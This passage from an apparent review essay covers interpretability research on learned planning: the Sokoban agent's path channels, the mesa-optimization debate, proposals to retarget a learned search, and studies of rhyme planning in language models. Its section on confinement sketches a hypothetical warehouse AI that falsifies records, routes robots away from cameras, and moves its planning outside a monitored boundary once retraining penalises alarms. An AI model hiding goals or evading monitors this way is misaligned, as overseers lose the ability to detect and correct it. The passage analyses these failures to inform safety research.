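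The agent's path starts as a copy of the box's path, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. The agent channels then extend this path back to the agent's position. The local next-move channels pick out the direction at the agent's square, and the pooled channels spread it across the grid for the output layer to use.

### How a path grows

A kernel is the 3 × 3 grid of weights that connects one channel to another. If its largest weight is off-centre, the kernel copies activations to a neighbouring square. These kernels extend a path one square at a time, in four stages. The small level below shows the four stages with invented numbers. It leaves out the agent, which we assume can always get behind the box. There is a wall below row 3.

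| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box | floor | floor | wall |
| **2** | floor | wall | wall | wall |
| **3** | floor | floor | target | wall |

1. **Start.** Kernels that read the board activate "down" and "right" at A1, where the box is. They also activate "right" at B3, because a push to the right from there puts a box on the target.
2. **Extend.** Forward kernels copy "down" from A1 to A2, and "right" from A1 to B1 and C1. Backward kernels copy "right" from B3 to A3. The downward path from the box now meets the path that leads to the target.
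3. **Prune.** The upper path runs into the wall at D1, where the "right" channel has a strong negative value. The backward kernels spread this value to C1, B1 and finally A1, just as they would spread a positive one. Suppose "right" at A1 falls from 0.6 to 0.3, while "down" stays at 0.6.
4. **Choose.** Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at every square. If each loses half of the other's value, "down" becomes 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 and "right" becomes 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Only "down" is left.

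The plan is now to push the box down twice and right twice. Other kernels make paths turn by copying activations from one direction's channels to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that extend paths in a straight line, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them. Negative values at targets, boxes and walls stop a path from growing too far.

### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last stage on a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target, one starting down and the other starting right. Both routes were active at first, but soon only the "down" route was, because the "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more strongly. When the team set the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

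The researchers tested pruning on a 20 × 20 level in which the path from the target first grows into a dead end. The original network backed out and found the right route. When they made the negative values near the wall positive, the network's plan went straight through the wall.

In a broader test on 512 levels, the team looked for moments when a path's activation at one square fell by more than half just after a neighbouring square had a negative value. Making the neighbour's value positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term channels. Short-term channels also use negative values to choose between directions, which may explain the difference.

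The best evidence that the explanation is useful comes from a repair. The output layer fits only 10 × 10 boards, so for larger boards the team replaced it with small probes that predict the next move. The probes chose the same move as the original layer 77.9% of the time on medium levels. With them, the network solved the dead-end level at 20 × 20 but failed at 30 × 30 and 40 × 40, because paths in its activations faded after 10 to 15 squares.

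Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the layers' activations by 1.2 kept the paths from fading, and the network solved the 40 × 40 version. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, so long paths probably also depend on other channels.

The mechanism seems to recur across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks and automatically labelled the channels that predicted a particular kind of move well enough. They found 28 to 36 box and agent channels in each network. All four networks had similar extension kernels, and most had the pattern of inhibition between directions.

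However, the neat kernels are averages, and most individual kernels in the "down" channels for boxes do not have the ideal pattern. Some behaviour also remains unexplained, including when the agent switches between boxes and why a slight change to an obstacle sometimes changes the whole plan.

### How much of the network the plan fills

The path channels make up 59 of the 96 channels (61%) and are in all three layers. The eight next-move channels bring the total to 67. The planner therefore makes up most of the network's recurrent core, and hardly any of it could count as a separate part that the rest of the network uses.

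To test which channels carry the plan from one move to the next, the team erased the long-term memory of a group of channels. At each step, they replaced the group's stored activations with those the network would have had if it had seen only the previous position. The channels could still compute within a step, but they kept no information from before the previous position.

| Memory erased in | Fall in solve rate, medium levels |
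|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

(The paper leaves it unclear whether these are percentage points or percentages of the original solve rate, which was 76.6%. The path channels' result would leave a solve rate of 19% in the first case and about 32% in the second.)

The third row matters most because it compares groups of equal size. Erasing memory in 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing it in the 37 others, but the agent still needs channels in the less damaging group. A channel that marks the targets loses little when its memory is erased, because the network can rebuild it from a single observation of the board. The next-move channels were also in this group, and every move depends on them.

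The true share devoted to planning could be higher than 61%. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from what was on the board, then added the directions of future moves as inputs. For the 21 unlabelled channels, this raised the average correlation between predicted and actual activations from 15.5% to 40.2%. For the combined path channels, it rose from 23.4% to 48.0%. The unlabelled channels therefore also contain some information about the plan. The researchers think these channels affect moves only through the short-term path channels, and that they sometimes matter on harder levels.

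Many of the network's channels are copies. For example, six channels represent box moves to the right. Some copies cover different time spans, and others help a path grow faster. A kernel reaches only one square in each direction, so a copy in each layer lets a path advance several squares before the next move. These copies are more useful than the near duplicates that dropout seems to encourage in image classifiers, but they make it harder to disable planning by removing a few channels.

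Planning uses most of the network's channels but less than half of its weights. About 0.8 million of the 1.29 million weights are in the output layer, which only turns the finished plan into a move.

### Is there a separate goal or evaluator?

A conventional planner has one component that proposes moves, another that predicts their results and a third that scores the outcomes. This network uses the same activations to represent a path and to determine whether to keep it. Taufeeque and colleagues call these activations analogous to a value function, which estimates how good a position or plan is. A conference talk on the work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, more cautiously calls them "sort of a value function".

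The caution is justified, because the strength of a path is only loosely related to the reward it will earn. In one experiment, the team placed two unfinished paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path, even though every extra step reduces the reward. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter had two, the network chose the shorter one. It therefore favours whichever path connects first. That is usually the shorter one, so in ordinary play the network appears to prefer short paths.

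The network outputs an estimate of future reward, but this estimate is a by-product of training and plays no part in choosing the move. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for separate values for competing plans and found none. A probe that read the whole board could reproduce the estimate almost perfectly, probably by counting the squares on the agent's planned path.

The network also shows no sign of a component that evaluates the whole board. It plans for each box separately, although much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes getting in each other's way. In one level, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, a plan that an evaluator comparing complete solutions should reject.

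The object channels are the closest thing the agent has to a representation of a goal. Most of them mark only where the targets are, much as some of the maze agent's channels tracked the cheese. The rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be spread across the kernels that start and stop paths at targets.

The researchers have given different answers on whether the network is a mesa-optimizer. The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. But *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the same work from FAR.AI, the team's research organization, called the network a mesa-optimizer. The 2025 paper, which found paths competing with each other, says the network settles the question of whether mesa-optimizers exist.

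The agent's planning can fairly be called search, because it extends several paths, compares them and discards those that score worse. But a mesa-optimizer also needs an explicitly represented objective, and the agent's score is mostly a side effect of how paths grow. The score works because paths that grow quickly to a target are usually also ones that solve the level.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler network from the start of this research. It solves mazes by spreading negative values back from dead ends, and these pass a junction only if every branch beyond it is negative. The post calls the network technically a learned optimizer, but says its range of goals is too narrow to reveal much about more capable ones. The Sokoban network handles a harder problem but has the same limitation, since it too can only connect things to targets.

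### How much the convolutional design explains

The plan may be this easy to read largely because of the network's design. A convolution applies the same weights at every square, so one rule for extending a path has to work everywhere, and researchers need to understand it only once. Every channel also has the same layout as the board, so researchers can read a plan almost like a map.

The design therefore provides much, but not all, of the reuse that other networks have to learn. Rotating the board turns a push to the right into a push downward, so one rule could serve all four directions. But an ordinary convolution has no built-in way to use this symmetry, and the network learned separate channels and kernels for each direction. The double-addition networks similarly learned the same operation twice.

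Guez and colleagues provide some evidence that the layout helps a network learn the game. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of ordinary levels, while a similar LSTM without convolutions solved 74%. But nobody in these studies looked for a plan inside the LSTM, so the comparison doesn't show whether it had one or, if it did, whether that plan was less tidy.

Recurrence seems less important for readability. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a ResNet, which has convolutions but no memory from one move to the next. A probe for box moves had an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for DRC(3,3), although the team measured the two on different levels. The ResNet recomputes its plan from scratch at every move, mostly in its early and middle layers. It solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC(3,3).

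Sokoban's rules also help, because a push affects only neighbouring squares, which suits a 3 × 3 kernel. Chess pieces can move much further, but Leela's look-ahead is also tied to particular squares, perhaps because Leela, like the Sokoban agent, has separate activations for each square. A language model's activations have no such layout, so a plan in them could be much harder to recognize. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, or LSTMs without convolutions, might learn a different algorithm.

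### Could clustering have found the planner?

The team found the path channels by labelling the original network's channels by hand and, in the four other networks, testing each channel against kinds of move they already knew about. Neither method is likely to reveal a group of channels with an unexpected function.

One search in the 2024 study did not depend on labels. It used sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features. Every interpretable feature the autoencoders found was already in a single channel. Channels also predicted the next move more accurately than the autoencoder features did, by an average of 5.9 percentage points in F1. So single channels are good units of analysis in this network, unlike in the recurrent networks where Saha and colleagues had to mix units to separate the tasks.

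Sparse autoencoders are used to find individual features, but they don't show which ones work together. Neither paper by Taufeeque and colleagues reports running a clustering algorithm on the weights or activations. Doing so would be valuable because most channels now have labels, so researchers could check whether the clusters match them.

The n-cut method might not separate one path from another well. It ignores the signs of weights, so it would count the inhibition between competing directions as a strong link, along with the kernels that turn corners. This could put most of the path channels in one large cluster. That cluster would describe the planner reasonably well, but it would contain most of the network and so do little to narrow down where to look. Clustering by activity might instead split the path channels by direction or by how far ahead they plan, which would divide a single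 planning process into several groups.

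## Whether modules could confine or expose learned search

The Sokoban planner takes up most of its network, so a module containing it would leave little outside. Researchers can still read its plans square by square. Exposing a learned search is therefore a different aim from confining it, and most of the debate has been about exposing it.

### Retargeting the search

The most ambitious plan for using an exposed search comes from John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The proposal, which Wentworth calls "Just Retarget the Search", has three steps:

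1. Find the network's internal concept for whatever its developers want it to pursue, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search so that this concept becomes its goal.

A network that runs warehouse robots might search for plans that make stock records look accurate to inspectors, even though its developers wanted the records to be accurate. If the search reads its goal from one place in the network, the developers could replace that goal with the network's own concept of an accurate record. The network would then apply its planning skill to the intended goal.

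This depends on two assumptions. The first is that the network has a usable concept of the intended goal. Wentworth expects this because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts. *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) illustrates the hypothesis with a gas. Collisions between molecules quickly wipe out almost all information about their starting positions, so any observer, human or not, will describe the gas by its energy, volume and number of particles.

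The other assumption is that the network has learned a general-purpose search, which can work towards any goal it receives. If the goal is instead built into every step of the search, there is no separate goal to swap.

If both assumptions hold, retargeting solves the problem of networks learning unintended goals. It doesn't help developers choose the right goal, and Wentworth would not trust it with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. Developers might also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when it is only partly formed. At the end of 2025, retargeting was still the last step in *The Plan*. One reader objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI might not form them naturally.

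### Would there be a search to retarget?

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah of DeepMind called the proposal an interesting baseline but preferred more complicated safety schemes because they don't assume that the network runs a retargetable search. Shah thinks that assumption will probably be false of the systems that matter. The more complicated schemes also lose less of their effectiveness when interpretability tools are weak. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other, and one could point to active neurons as a sign that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, but retargeting can't use such partial information.

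Search takes a lot of computation, so Shah doubts that it will dominate. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare a million, but picking the best of those narrows the options by a factor of only 10⁶, so the process that proposed them must already have narrowed the options by a factor of 10⁹⁴. If the proposals come from habits that suit the old goal, they may all be bad for a new one.

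Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to work by brute force, and that many shortcuts don't depend on the goal. One way to find a shortcut is to solve an easier version of the problem. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and its length is a rough guide to which squares are worth exploring. The same method works for any other destination.

Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole network is a single search with one fixed goal, and training would probably fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal. In the other, search is a subroutine that the rest of the network calls with many different subgoals. Wentworth had the second design in mind and proposed replacing only the goal of the outermost call, so the network could still set its own subgoals. Shah found this design plausible and saw no obvious reason for retargeting to fail,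 but still expected real systems to be more specialized, with search in a minor role.

Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, the chess engine. Its search is general, but it is fast because of shortcuts that only help it win. If its goal were to collect pawns instead, its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Others replied that the most dangerous systems will handle many tasks, so they can't rely so heavily on shortcuts for any one task.

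The small game-playing agents can't settle this disagreement, because each was trained on a single reward, which put little pressure on it to keep its goal separate from its planning. A language model gets a new task in almost every prompt, so it is more likely to contain a retargetable search. Wentworth makes a similar argument about people, who can work towards almost any objective an employer gives them, though they mostly act out of habit.

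Exposing a learned search could be useful even if retargeting it fails. One commenter pointed out that developers who could read the search's goal could stop training when they saw the wrong one, change the training and start again. A deceptive network might hide its goal, so another suggestion was to monitor the network from the start of training, before it can hide anything.

### Heuristics mixed with fragments of search

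*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, argues that there will be no separate optimizer to find. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. Without time to work through a tree of possible moves, the grandmaster relies on habits formed by years of doing so. The post predicts that networks will use a similar stack of heuristics (rules of thumb) with pieces of search mixed in.

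In transformers and convolutional networks, activity passes through each layer once, so a network that did one step of search per layer could take only as many steps as it has layers. It would also have to learn a separate copy of the procedure in each layer. Heuristics can do the work of several steps at once, and they can be very good. Without its tree search, the network from AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, had a rating of 3055, roughly the level of a human professional.

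If this is right, search ability will increase gradually and look different in different settings, and findings from toy networks will be a poor guide to large ones. The post predicts, for instance, that a language model will use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could play both. It also predicts that networks trained on the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit) will not rediscover the textbook algorithm. A commenter expected that networks with enough layers would rediscover it, and a co-author of the post agreed that this result would change their mind.

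The Sokoban network seems to count against this view because it repeatedly applies the same path-extending operation, but the post makes an exception for networks with more recurrence, which can reuse their weights. Leela's chess network, where each layer runs once, fits the prediction better, since it has some look-ahead alongside preferences for certain kinds of moves.

A mixture of search fragments and heuristics would rule out retargeting, because changing one fragment's goal would leave the others unchanged. It would also make confinement difficult, since any boundary around the search would have to include heuristics that the network uses for everything else. Probes might still reveal parts of a plan.

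### What confinement would require

To confine a search, researchers need to find everything that takes part in it and control every route out. The warehouse engineers would have to do five things, each of which places a requirement on the module: find the planner, switch it off, keep the robots running without it, monitor it while it is on, and rely on the same boundary next month.

1. **Engineers can find it without knowing its function beforehand.** Suppose they look for units that predict the robots' routes. They find a group that plans routes but miss another that plans which records to falsify, because nobody thought to test for that.
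2. **Ablating it removes the search.** Suppose the engineers switch the planner off, and the robots still take roundabout routes that avoid the cameras. A second group of units was computing the same plans all along, and its output now decides the routes.
3. **It does little else.** Suppose the units that compare plans also estimate how close the robots are to people. Without them the robots run into staff, so the company has to switch the planner back on.
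4. **Its links to the rest of the network are few enough to monitor.** Suppose the planner sends out thousands of signals at every step, most of them harmless. The engineers check a sample, and the instruction to alter a record is in a signal they didn't check.
5. **It stays put under further training and on new inputs.** Suppose the company retrains the network and penalizes it whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Training reduces the penalty by moving the planning to units outside the boundary, and the monitor goes quiet. Even without retraining, images from the night cameras might activate a different set of planning units.

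Having few links is not enough if each can carry a lot of information. Ten signals with 16 distinguishable levels each have 16¹⁰ possible combinations, enough to specify one plan out of about a trillion. The engineers therefore also have to understand what the signals mean.

A module with a wider boundary is more likely to include all of the learned search, but it will also include more units that do other work. In the study by Han and colleagues, disabling more of the neurons behind one kind of reasoning impaired the other kinds more.

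Exposing a learned search requires much less than confining it. The engineers still have to find the search's goal, and the goal has to stay readable as the network changes, but they don't have to isolate or disable anything. Retargeting the search requires more than exposing it but less than confining it. The search can be spread across the network as long as every part takes its goal from the place the engineers edit. If a second copy of the old goal survives elsewhere, the network may pursue both goals.

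### Planning a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Unlike a board game, text has no board on which researchers can look for a plan. The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

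To test whether the model chose "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line, the researchers trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features. Few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers then traced which features had led to "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line.

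They tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which led to the words "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", the middle of the line changed to suit "habit".

In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time, even when the word spoiled the rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

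This is good evidence that the model can choose a word in advance and write towards it, but weaker evidence of search. Two candidate words were active together, but the experiment doesn't show that the model drafted a line for each and compared the lines. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of prompts.

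The planning features also don't form a dedicated planner. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in all sorts of text, so removing it would probably affect much more than poetry. An observer could use such features to read the plan, but they would be poorly suited to confining it.

### Replications in open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word both causes the model to produce that word (forward planning) and shapes the text leading up to it (backward planning).

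Their simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose "an" instead of "a" because "accountant" comes next. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. Switching off features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Multiplying those features' activations by five made models, including some of the smaller ones, more likely to choose correctly where they had failed.

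Couplets showed less planning. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a new one. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The model was planning forward, but it showed little sign of planning backward, because the words it wrote before the new rhyme did not make that rhyme any easier to reach.

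The two tasks also used different mechanisms, so an inspector who had found the one for rhyming would not have found the one behind "an accountant". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, as each becomes worth learning, instead of developing one general planner. This supports the prediction in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that search-like processes will vary with context.

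Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report signs of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the plan's location. They took pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. They copied all layers at once, at either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the other prompt's word, for the two largest models in each family.

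| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only the largest Gemma made much use of the newline. The others kept attending to the rhyme word as they generated text. Yet in the largest model of every family, probes at the newline could predict the coming rhyme. An observer could use such a probe for monitoring, but in most models, editing the representation it reads would not change the rhyme. Changing a plan can therefore require editing a different location from the one where it was read.

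In the Gemma model, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. Changing only what these heads carried between those two positions produced the other rhyme 57% of the time. This was about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the newline in the best single layer. Changing any one head had no measurable effect, so a search that tested heads one by one would have missed them. The percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts.

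Five heads would be few enough to monitor, and they are the closest any of these studies comes to finding a narrow channel for a plan in a language model. But the heads only carry information about the rhyme. Other parts of the model select the words and produce the line.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tried to reproduce the original Claude result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding features for a new rhyme word had an effect just before the model had to produce that word, but not at the newline. Random features also had the most influence at this last position, so finding a single effective position isn't enough to show planning. The Claude result is more persuasive because its effective position came several words before the rhyme.

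Jacopin also changed the newline while the models composed a whole line. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the first word of the line 703 times, but the rhyme did not change to match it. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out," starts with the added word and keeps the original rhyme.

These features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also replaced the newline's entire state with the state from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin thinks this limits where the Claude result applies but doesn't refute it, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger.

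### What carries over from small models

Researchers intervened on activations to locate look-ahead in Leela's network and a planned word in Claude 3.5 Haiku. So the methods seem to work in both game-playing networks and language models, even though the mechanisms differ.

The locations don't carry over reliably, even within one family of models. The newline plays a part in rhyming in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, but mapping the 12-billion-parameter version would not reveal this.

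Nearly all of this evidence is also about rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes a search for plans in other tasks, including code and cooking, but the available transcoders had no suitable features for those tasks. The models may plan in those areas in ways the method can't detect. Choosing a word six or seven words ahead is also very different from choosing a course of action for a warehouse.

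These models learn mostly by predicting human text, which Hanna and Ameisen suggest does little to encourage planning. If a model fails to prepare for a later word during this training, the human text still supplies the words that lead up to it. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs must continue from its own poorly prepared text, so this training may encourage more planning. The rhyme experiments don't test how much planning reinforcement learning adds, or where in the network that planning would appear.
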